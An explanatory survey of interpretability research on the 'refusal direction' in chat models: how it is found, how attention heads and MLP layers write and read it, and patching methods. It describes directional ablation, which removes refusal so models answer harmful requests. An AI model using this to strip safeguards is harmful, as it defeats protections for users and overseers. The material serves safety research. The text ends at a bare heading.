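# How transformer components write and read the refusal direction

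## What is the refusal direction, and what does it mean to write or read it?

Chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma answer most requests but typically refuse harmful ones, such as a request for a tutorial on building a bomb. Developers train this behavior, known as refusal, into a model after it has learned to predict text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that each of 13 open chat models had one direction in the space of its internal activations that largely controlled whether it refused. Pushing the activations along that direction made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction made it answer harmful ones. Researchers call it the refusal direction. It is harder to determine which parts of the model add this direction to the activations and which parts respond to it.

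### The residual stream and the parts that add to it

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a reply, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Inside the model, each token position has its own vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer then changes it only by adding another vector to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

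Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that add to the stream, and they move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors, and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues separate a head into two circuits. The QK circuit (query and key) determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit (output and value) determines what it copies from them. A layer has many heads, which run in parallel. Textbooks usually present them as one block whose results the model joins together and multiplies by a single matrix. This is mathematically equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the stream, so researchers can study heads one at a time.

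The other kind of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. Only attention heads can therefore bring information about earlier words to the final position of a prompt. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the next-token probabilities.

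### Where the direction comes from

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a fixed format. A marker before the request opens the user's turn, and a few tokens after it close that turn and open the assistant's. The template tokens that matter here are the ones between the request and the reply, which are identical for every request.

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at a given layer and template token. They then took the difference between the two averages:

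r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which points in the same direction. The activations for any single request reflect much besides harmfulness, such as topic, language and phrasing. Averaging over many requests evens out most of that variation, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share. This leaves the systematic differences between the sets, which may not be refusal itself.

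Template tokens are a good place to measure because attention runs only backwards. An activation in the middle of a request contains no information about later words, while one at a template token after the request can reflect all of it. The template token is also the same in both sets, so its own identity cancels in the subtraction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adds that the final template token is the last position the model processes before it starts to reply. Across four models, activations at that token varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at positions inside the text in the three models with a reported comparison. Fewer dimensions leave less room for unrelated differences. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety behavior in current models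 relies too heavily on information gathered in the template region, which would help explain why simple attacks succeed.

The procedure yields one candidate direction for every combination of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by testing them on held-out instructions. The best token is often, but not always, the last one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last position for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. That paper also contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two contrasts overlap heavily in a model that refuses most harmful requests, but they define the refusal direction differently, so numbers measured with one may not hold for the other.

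### What happens when researchers add or remove it

A difference in average activations is only a correlation. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in many ways, and a model could clearly represent the difference without using it. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the effects of both removing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

In the removal test, called directional ablation, they took the direction out of the residual stream at every layer and every position while the model ran:

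x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ · x is the dot product, which measures how much of the direction the vector x contains. The subtraction sets that amount to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. The addition test added r to the stream only at the layer where r was measured, while the model processed harmless requests.

The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged free of harmful content. On harmful instructions, ablation cut the refusal score of Llama-3 8B from 0.95 to 0.01 and its safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. About one in seven replies were therefore still judged safe, though almost none contained a listed phrase. Some of those may be refusals that use phrases not on the list, and others may be answers too vague or muddled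 to do harm.

Phrase matching is a crude measure. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a comparison in which phrase matching agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier WildGuard reached 0.61. But a fall from 0.95 to 0.01 is too large to attribute to the phrase list, and a separate classifier also detected most of it.

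Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the group's April 2024 post previewing the work, gives examples from Gemma 7B. The altered model replied that providing a list of five machine learning books would be unethical, and when asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification can be harmful. For the post, the group had chosen each direction only by how well removing it stopped refusal, so the selection did not guarantee that adding it would cause refusal. The group did not find the result surprising, since earlier work had used a harmfulness direction to raise Vicuna 13B's refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

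Together, the two tests establish more than either would alone. Removal shows that these models need something along this direction to refuse normally, and addition shows that more of it is enough to trigger refusal. If removing a direction garbled all output, for example, that would also lower the refusal score, but adding the direction would not produce fluent refusals.

Later groups have repeated at least part of this on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* ran both interventions as checks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the direction in OLMo-3 and saw refusal fall from 0.25 to 0.00, while the model's accuracy at moral judgment barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). Because refusal started at only 0.25, this is a weaker test of removal than the one on Llama-3 8B, but it is evidence that ablation can leave related abilities largely intact. The strength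 of the effect varies between models. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that, after removal, the newer model retained between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than its predecessor.

None of this settles what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use the name for convenience and allow that the direction may represent harm or danger, or nothing a person could name. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, have since found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to cause a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request. *Minionese* (2026) notes that Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the instruction and refusal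 at the template tokens after it. Whether there is a single refusal direction is also open to dispute, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them has much the same effect.

### Writing and reading

Because every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any point is a sum that anyone can take apart again. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the update for one layer as the old vector, plus one term for each attention head, plus one term for the MLP layer. Stacking these updates from the first layer to the last gives, at each token position:

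final stream = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

The dot product with r̂ is linear, so the amount of the refusal direction in the final stream is the sum of the amounts in the embedding, each head's output, and each MLP layer's output. A component writes the direction when its term in this sum is not zero. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scores attention heads this way, by projecting each head's contribution onto a target direction and averaging over prompts.

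Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A head whose output is (1, 2) writes

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

units of the direction. Its output splits into (1.32, 1.76), which lies along r̂, and a remainder of (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to it and has no part in the write. Suppose the embedding is (0.5, −0.25), worth 0.1 units, and an MLP layer adds (−1, 0), worth −0.6. The stream is now (0.5, 1.75) and contains 0.1 + 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.7 units. The MLP layer has written the direction too, with a negative sign, and so works against the head. A second head with the output (4, −3) would add a much longer vector than either and write nothing at all, since 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

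A head that writes 2.2 units on every prompt shifts the harmful and harmless averages equally, so it contributes nothing to r. If the same head writes 2.2 units on harmful requests and 1.0 on harmless ones, it contributes 1.2 units of the difference. These differences, summed over the embedding and all the components before the layer where r was measured, equal the length of r exactly, so they fully account for how r is written.

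A component reads the refusal direction when changing the amount of it in the component's input changes the component's output. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) lists the places where the architecture allows this, which are the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads and the input matrices of the MLP layers. More of the direction can therefore change where a head attends, or what it copies from the positions it already attends to.

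The size of a read can't be calculated as a sum, because a component's response to the direction can depend on everything else in the stream. Suppose a unit in an MLP layer adds the two entries of its input, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the stream (0.5, 1.75), the result is −0.75, so the unit outputs zero. Removing the direction from the stream lowers the result further and the output stays at zero, so by that test the unit does not read the direction. But adding r̂ to the original stream gives (1.1, 2.55), and the output rises to 0.65. Whether a test detects the read therefore depends on the starting stream and on whether the experimenter adds or removes the direction.

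Normalization rescales the stream before each component takes its input, so a large write perpendicular to r̂ can reduce how much of the direction later components receive, even though the amount in the stream has not changed. Elhage and colleagues set this aside as a matter of scaling, which is reasonable for most purposes, but the rescaling means that a write of 2.2 units has no fixed effect on later components. Measuring reads requires intervening on individual components, for example by patching in activations from another prompt.

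The 2024 tests did not intervene on individual components. Ablation removes the direction everywhere at once. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) points out that ablation establishes that a refusal direction exists and that removing it suppresses refusal, but not which components write it. A direction measured at the input to layer 15, counting layers from zero, could come from any mixture of the embedding, 15 attention blocks and 15 MLP layers. In a model with 32 heads per layer, counting each head separately gives 496 possible contributors. The addition test, in turn, doesn't show which components read the direction, since a vector added at one layer reaches the input of every component after it, and any of them could turn it into a refusal.

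Arditi and colleagues first tried to find these components. According to their post, they searched for a refusal circuit by patching individual heads and neurons, which showed its rough outlines but gave them little insight, so they turned to directions instead. They still did not fully understand how a model computes the refusal direction from harmful text, or how the direction leads to the words of a refusal.

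## How can a component's part in refusal be measured?

The simplest measure of a component's part in refusal is how much more of the direction it writes on harmful requests than on harmless ones, at the template token that r comes from:

attribution of c = r̂ · (mean output of c on harmful requests − mean output of c on harmless requests)

Arditi and colleagues call the projection of a component's output onto r̂ direct feature attribution. It requires no intervention on the model. But a component with a high attribution may not matter for refusal, because later layers can cancel what it wrote or fail to respond to it. A component can also matter a great deal despite a low attribution. For example, an early head might copy the word "bomb" to the template token in a form perpendicular to r̂, which an MLP layer then converts into the refusal direction. Only the MLP layer would have a high attribution,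 even though its output along r̂ depends on the head.

Researchers can trace an attention head's attribution back to the head's inputs. The head's OV circuit is a matrix W, and r̂ · (Wx) = (Wᵀr̂) · x for any input x. The head's output along r̂ therefore depends only on the input's component along Wᵀr̂, and researchers can check which earlier positions contain that direction. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses this to follow the refusal direction back through the layers. The method treats attention weights and normalization as fixed, so it does not explain why a head attended to a position.

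### Swapping activations between prompts

To find out whether refusal depends on a component, a researcher has to change the component and see what happens. The standard method is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output it had on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which for refusal goes as follows:

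1. Choose a harmful and a harmless prompt that are otherwise alike.
2. Run the model on one of them, the source, and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the result has moved toward the source prompt's result.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Researchers often report the movement as a fraction:

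effect = (patched result − unpatched result) / (source result − unpatched result)

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that this one component carried the whole difference between the prompts.

Patching a component's activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one tests whether the component is sufficient to cause refusal, and the reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. The general literature calls these tests denoising and noising, respectively, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that they are not symmetric. If a model refuses only when heads A and B both signal harm, patching one head's harmful output into a harmless prompt doesn't cause a refusal, because the other signal is missing, but patching a harmless output into either head on a harmful prompt stops one. If one signal is enough, either head can cause a refusal and neither is necessary.

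In an earlier post titled *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), Arditi and Obeso found six heads in Llama-2-7B-chat that could trigger refusal. When they gave these heads their outputs from a harmful prompt, doubled in strength, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. When they gave the heads their outputs from a harmless prompt while the model processed a harmful one, or removed the heads, the model still refused strongly. They concluded that the heads were sufficient but not necessary for refusal, and that other pathways could also trigger it. Running only one of these two kinds of test would have made the heads look either decisive or irrelevant, depending on which was run.

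A sufficiency test is also biased toward late components. A late layer's output on the harmful prompt is computed from earlier outputs that already reflect the harmful request, so patching it can restore refusal without showing where the signal arose. For the same reason, Arditi and Obeso were not surprised that patching the entire stream worked in early layers at the word "pie", which in effect swaps the word, and in late layers at the last token, which in effect swaps the answer. The informative result came from a third region, at a template token in the early and middle layers, where patching made the model refuse while it still treated the request as being about pie.

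### Which prompts to pair

Patching only finds components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Arditi and Obeso used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with objects such as a bomb or a gun in one set and a sandwich or a teddy bear in the other. They padded the prompts so that the positions lined up. This design controls well for wording, but it can't reveal a head that responds to a stated intention to hurt someone, since no prompt states one. It also can't separate recognizing harm from refusing, because the harmful prompt is always the one the model refuses.

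Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt pairs for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a finding. Random components are a useful control in both cases. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies a different behavior, compares patching the proposed circuit with patching the same number of randomly chosen heads outside it, and attributes the behavior to the circuit only if patching the circuit has a larger effect.

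When there is no suitable second prompt, researchers can use ablation, which replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average. A component may never output zero on real text, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, warns that zero ablation inherently takes the model outside its normal range. The resulting damage may have little to do with the component's normal function.

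### What counts as a change in refusal

Patching also needs a numerical outcome to compare before and after. The choice depends partly on how far through the process the researcher wants to follow the patch's effect.

The amount of r̂ in the residual stream at a chosen layer is the natural outcome to measure when studying how components write the direction. It doesn't capture what later layers do with the direction or any route to refusal that bypasses the direction.

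The gap between the scores of refusing and complying first tokens (their logits, before the model turns them into probabilities) covers reading as well. Arditi and Obeso subtracted the logit of "Sure" from that of "Sorry". Arditi and colleagues later used more tokens: they added up the probability P of first tokens that typically open a refusal, and took log(P / (1 − P)). Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compare a set R of refusing tokens with a set C of complying ones:

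refusal evidence = log Σ exp(logit of each token in R) − log Σ exp(logit of each token in C)

Weng and colleagues also apply their score in the middle of the network, by passing the residual stream through the model's final normalization and unembedding before and after each module. The change in score measures how much refusal the module writes in terms of output words, which differs from how much it writes along r̂. An early component can write a lot along r̂ that only turns into words many layers later, and it would get a low score.

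Logits are more practical than probabilities because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, components add to them roughly linearly. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that a patch can shrink the logit gap simply by damaging the model, since a damaged model's output is less skewed toward any one token. Checking the individual logits helps to catch this.

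The first token may also be a poor guide to the rest of the reply. When Arditi and Obeso patched their six heads at normal strength, the model's reply began with a cheerful offer to help with the pie, then warned that it could not provide a recipe containing drugs. It is unclear whether this reply counts as a refusal. In models that reason before they answer, the first generated token may not be part of the answer, so Weng and colleagues measure just before the first visible answer token.

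Judging whole replies avoids these problems but is too coarse for ranking components. If ten heads each contribute a tenth of a refusal, removing any one of them may change no reply, so all ten look unimportant. This method can also score gibberish as non-refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports an attempt to find a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B in which removing attention from the first layers cut the refusal score to zero. The replies had become gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases, and the mistake was found only because someone read them.

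*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of constructing the second prompt could lead to different interpretations of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

### Direct and total effects

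Attribution and patching can give different numbers for the same component, even with good prompts and a good outcome measure. Suppose that on a harmful request, head A writes 2.0 units of the refusal direction, while head B and a later MLP layer each write 1.0. On a matching harmless request, A writes only 0.2, and a researcher patches that value into the harmful run.

| | Harmful run | A patched, everything else held fixed | A patched, later layers free to respond |
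|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Head B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later MLP layer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The direct effect of the patch is −1.8, the change in A's own write. The total effect is −1.1, because the MLP layer receives a different input and writes 0.7 more. Direct attribution measures only the direct effect, while ordinary patching measures the total effect. Both are correct, but a researcher would credit A with about a quarter of the 4.0 units using patching and nearly half using attribution.

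Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = total change in the outcome − change in the component's direct effect

which here is −1.1 − (−1.8) = 0.7. Their outcome was the logit of the correct next word, but the subtraction works for any outcome to which components add linearly.

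Later layers can also amplify a change. Weng and colleagues patched attention outputs in models that refuse, then reset the later MLP outputs to the values they had before the patch. This removed much of the patch's effect on refusal evidence, substantially more than resetting later attention outputs did. In that experiment, the MLP layers were largely passing the change on, so direct attribution alone would have understated attention's role.

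### How much do later components compensate?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a baseball player plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the full explanation for why models learn such backups, as earlier work had proposed it was.

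Rushing and Nanda then replaced individual heads in several model families, on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be negligible on one word and exceed the head's original effect on the next. They found it somewhat reassuring that self-repair was incomplete. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so those few should stay near the top of the list even if their effects are greatly underestimated, though components near the cutoff could be missed.

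Part of this compensation comes from no component at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, which lowers the scale to S′ and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

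If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Zero ablation seems particularly prone to this. On the words where one head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, zeroing the head lowered the scale every time, while substituting its output on other text lowered it 91% of the time.

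Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to normalization, but treat this figure as only a rough indication. Researchers usually correct for this effect by freezing the normalization scale at its value from the original run, as McGrath and colleagues did when calculating direct effects. Measuring the amount of r̂ in the raw residual stream avoids the final rescaling, though every component still receives a normalized input.

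A more recent explanation is that most compensation is going on before anyone removes anything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts already push against the component in the intact model, and that removing the component merely releases them. To test this, they changed a component's signal by degrees, on a scale λ that runs from 1 (the original value) to −1 (the value on the opposite prompt), and fitted a straight line:

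contribution of the later part = baseline + γλ

In the example above, the MLP layer would write 1.35 − 0.35λ, which gives 1.0 in the original run (λ = 1) and 1.7 after the full swap (λ = −1). When A is halfway between its two values, this formula gives 1.35, but a backup that switches on only once A's signal is nearly gone would still write 1.0. Zero ablation is a problem because setting A to zero corresponds to λ = −1.22, which is beyond the harmless value.

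Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models whether statements were true. Of 81 later directions that the change could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. The fitted lines predicted responses at intermediate doses left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the tasks and units of analysis differ. They selected directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of opposing directions may not hold for a model as a whole.

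Some backups may still be nearly inactive until another component fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing the three main heads that copy the name lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensated. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's behavior in the intact model can always tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and look for candidates whose removal has a larger effect when the main heads are gone. In the example, removing the MLP layer has an effect of 1.0 unit in the intact model and 1.7 after the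 patch to A, an increase of 0.7.

These studies concern facts, names and ordinary text, so we can't assume the 70% figure applies to refusal. But the issue matters for refusal too. If a model still refuses after its six "refusal heads" are removed, either other heads took over or other pathways were strong enough all along, and removing the six heads doesn't show which.

### Following one route at a time

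Path patching can show where a response comes from. Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes what one component, the receiver, gets from another, the sender:

new input to receiver = old input − sender's original output + sender's output on the other prompt

The researcher recomputes the receiver and lets its new output continue through the model, either everywhere or only along a chosen route. Sending A's harmless value only to the MLP layer raises that layer's write to 1.7 while A's own 2.0 units stay in the stream, for a total of 4.7, a change of +0.7. Sending the harmless value only along the direct route gives 2.2, a change of −1.8. These changes add up exactly to the total effect of −1.1 because the example has only two routes and a linear outcome. In a real model, routes can interact, so their separate effects may not add up to the total.

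Path patching can show whether a component A writes the refusal direction itself or affects refusal only through a later MLP layer, which ordinary patching cannot do. If A acts only through the MLP layer, patching the direct route has no effect. If A writes the direction and the MLP layer amplifies it, patching either route has an effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses path patching to search for a chain of components from the input to the output, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of routes. Researchers can then test a proposed circuit strictly by patching every route outside it and checking that the behavior survives.

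Testing only the direct connection between components can miss a dependence between them, though. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared removing a group of retrieval heads entirely with cutting only their direct input to selected backup heads. Full removal increased the backup heads' contribution, while cutting the direct input left it about the same or slightly lower. The backup heads were evidently responding to something besides that direct input.

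### Approximations for large models

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,056 heads and MLP layers, and more than half a million direct routes from one of them to a later one. Patching them all, one run at a time, is impractical. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (source activation − current activation) · gradient of the outcome with respect to that activation

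Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect on a chosen outcome. The outcome can be an internal quantity, such as the projection of the activations onto a direction. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses the projection onto a single feature's direction and ranks attention heads by how strongly they drive it. With the refusal direction r̂ as the target, the same calculation would also include a component's indirect effect through other components that write r̂, which direct attribution leaves out.

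Attribution patching assumes that the model responds linearly, so it fails when a unit switches on or off. The MLP unit in the earlier example added its two inputs, subtracted 3 and output zero if the result was negative. On the stream (0.5, 1.75) its gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts that adding r̂ will have no effect, but the output rises to 0.65. If r̂ is then removed from that higher point, the method predicts a fall of 1.4, although the output can fall by only 0.65. Attribution patching has trouble with dormant backups for much the same reason. In Gong and colleagues' test, gradient scores from the intact model ranked a true backup above another head only 58 to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their own method did so 94% of the time.

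Attribution patching is therefore best used to narrow the search. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used it this way to study refusal in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They patched whole layers to find the influential ones, scored the components inside those layers with attribution patching, and then ran exact patching on the MLP layers and the five highest-scoring heads. This is a sensible use of limited computing power, but a head whose effect the gradient underestimates is never tested with exact patching.

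Attribution graphs apply a similar calculation to features instead of whole components. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations into many features, few of which are active at once and many of which have a recognizable meaning. To build a graph, researchers typically replace the MLP layers with related sparse networks, hold the attention weights and normalization scales fixed for one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

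edge weight = activation of the earlier feature × its linear effect on the later feature's input

The resulting graph can suggest a chain of intermediate steps, for example from a feature for explosives to one for dangerous requests and on to the words of a refusal. The sparse networks that replace the original layers reproduce them imperfectly, and whatever they miss goes into error terms with no interpretation. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to the word "bomb". A chain found this way is a hypothesis about one prompt, which patching the original model can test. Arditi and colleagues' post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, suggested circuits of sparse features as a good way to study how models generate the refusal direction.

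## Which attention heads and MLP layers write the direction?

*Refusal mechanisms* identified the first candidates, six heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. Patching caused refusal without changing the topic at one template token, the opening bracket of the marker that closes the user's turn, in layers 5 to 15. Arditi and Obeso then patched separate components at that bracket and traced most of the effect to attention outputs in layers 5 to 10 of the model's 32. Six heads in those layers had a patching score above 0.005. That threshold is low if a score of 1 means full recovery of refusal, as is usual, so some of the six may have little effect on their own.

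The six heads write in similar directions. For each head, Arditi and Obeso subtracted the average output on harmless prompts from the average output on harmful ones, then averaged the six vectors into a single refusal direction. Adding this vector at the bracket in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it there suppressed refusal of harmful ones. Removing the six heads had not stopped the model from refusing, probably because other components write along the same direction. Subtracting the direction would cancel their contributions too.

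Arditi and Obeso found the same four heads under every prompt format they tried, so the finding doesn't depend on one template. But they defined the direction from the heads' outputs rather than the residual stream, so we can't tell from their results what share of the whole direction these heads write.

### Early and late writers

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, examined the same model and found much later heads. They took harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, and had GPT-4 turn each one into a harmless counterpart, for example by changing a request about stealing personal information into one about protecting it. They then scored each head and MLP layer by how much its output favored a refusing first word over a complying one:

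score of c = (output of c) · (unembedding of "Sorry" − unembedding of "Sure")

A few attention heads dominated the direct effect on the score, and components before about layer 20 had little. The strongest head for refusal was in layer 21, and the strongest for compliance was in layer 26. When He and colleagues translated the layer 21 head's output into words, they got fragments of "sorry" on harmful prompts and greetings such as "Hello" and "welcome" on harmless ones. No single MLP layer contributed much to refusal, though the one in layer 22 contributed strongly to compliance.

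The two sets of heads are compatible, because heads that write the direction early score low when the score is based on output words. The late heads that He and colleagues found are better candidates for reading the direction than for writing it, although a head can do both. The scores also depend on the choice of words. He and colleagues chose the two words that best matched a direction separating harmful from safe prompts. For Vicuna-7B, these were "Unfortunately" and "Title", and "Title" only makes sense as a sign of compliance if answers often open with a title. They also scored the heads without patching or removing them, so we don't know whether refusal depends on the head in layer 21.

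Studies that measure the direction itself place the components that write it earlier. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports that the refusal direction typically becomes stable in the middle layers and rarely appears in early ones. Siu and colleagues looked for the layer where removing the direction from the residual stream best suppressed refusal, in four open models of roughly 2 to 24 billion parameters. In all four, the best layer was between 40% and 55% of the way through the network, such as layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The components that write the direction measured at that layer must all come before it.

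### How the writing is divided

Siu and colleagues then split the direction at that layer into the contributions of earlier components. They used 256 harmful prompts from six public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and treated all the heads in a layer as one attention block. The share of each block or MLP layer is its attribution, as defined earlier, divided by the length of r, so the shares add up to 1. They report shares for the smallest set of components they could find where removing the direction from the components' outputs still suppressed refusal. These sets contained 28 to 48% of the earlier components and accounted for 50 to 63% of the direction. The rest of the direction came from components that each contributed too little to be included.

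In all four models, the largest single contributions came from attention blocks. Individual MLP layers contributed less, and their contributions were more spread out. However, 32 of the 45 components in the four sets were MLP layers, so their combined share could be large. Phi-4-mini's set had only two attention blocks and nine MLP layers.

Early writes can also last. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2, an attention block 7 to 10 layers before the measurement contributed more than many later components, so later layers had evidently not cancelled what it wrote.

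A component's share can be a poor guide to its effect on refusal. In Qwen3-4B, leaving the MLP at layer 12 or layer 14 out of the intervention made it about 10 percentage points less effective at suppressing refusal, even though both MLPs had negative shares, which would suggest that they work against refusal. This may be because the share measures a difference between two averages. Suppose an MLP layer writes 2.0 units of the direction on harmful requests and 2.5 on harmless ones. It contributes −0.5 to r, but removing its write on a harmful request still takes 2.0 units out of the stream. Compensation by later components could also explain the result.

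Reblitz-Richardson measured how specifically each head in OLMo-3-7B writes to the refusal decision, at the last template token before the reply. The top head, in layer 16, accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. A list of six heads, as in the Llama-2 study, would therefore miss more than half of the total in this model. The two studies used different models and methods, though, so the writing may really be concentrated in fewer heads in Llama-2.

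### Heads carry the information, MLP layers work on it

In a transformer, only attention heads move information between positions, so an MLP layer at a template token can write a harm-dependent amount of the direction only after a head has brought information about the request to that token.

Tan followed this transfer through an 18-layer model in *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, an undated application to the MATS research program. The two prompts in each of three pairs differed by one word, such as "bomb" against "table". Up to layer 3, both prompts in a pair had the same amount of the refusal direction at the last token. A gap then grew steadily until layer 12 and changed little after that.

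Patching the residual stream showed the information moving from the word that differed to the last token. Before about layer 6, only patches at that word affected the model's tendency to refuse, and after layer 12, only patches at the last token did. In between, patches at both positions had an effect, which gradually shifted to the last token.

Tan then patched groups of components, replacing their outputs on harmful prompts with their outputs on the harmless versions. Patching the early MLP layers at the differing word, or the middle or late MLP layers at the last token, moved the refusal measure at least halfway to its harmless value. Among the attention layers, only the middle ones at the last token had an effect this large. This pattern suggests that early MLP layers compute the word's meaning, middle attention heads carry the result to the last token, and MLP layers there process it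 further.

Of the 48 heads in the middle layers, eight attended strongly from the last token to the differing word. Replacing these heads' outputs on the harmful prompts with their outputs on the harmless ones moved the refusal measure 90% of the way to its harmless value, and the model began to answer the harmful prompts. These heads also wrote more of the refusal direction than other heads did, but not more of a random direction, so their outputs weren't simply larger overall. The reverse patch was less convincing, since it moved the measure 70% of the way toward refusal but the model refused only one of the three harmless requests.

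This is weak evidence for a general mechanism, because it comes from only three prompt pairs, and on more varied prompts the eight heads did not seem to affect the refusal rate. Patching single layers usually had no effect, which Tan attributes to self-repair and to many components contributing. Tan calls the project a largely negative result and doubts that Gemma 2B has a clean refusal circuit. The transfer in the middle layers is more credible than the role of the particular heads, because it fits the architecture and matches the layers where other studies find the direction.

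### A gate head and its amplifiers

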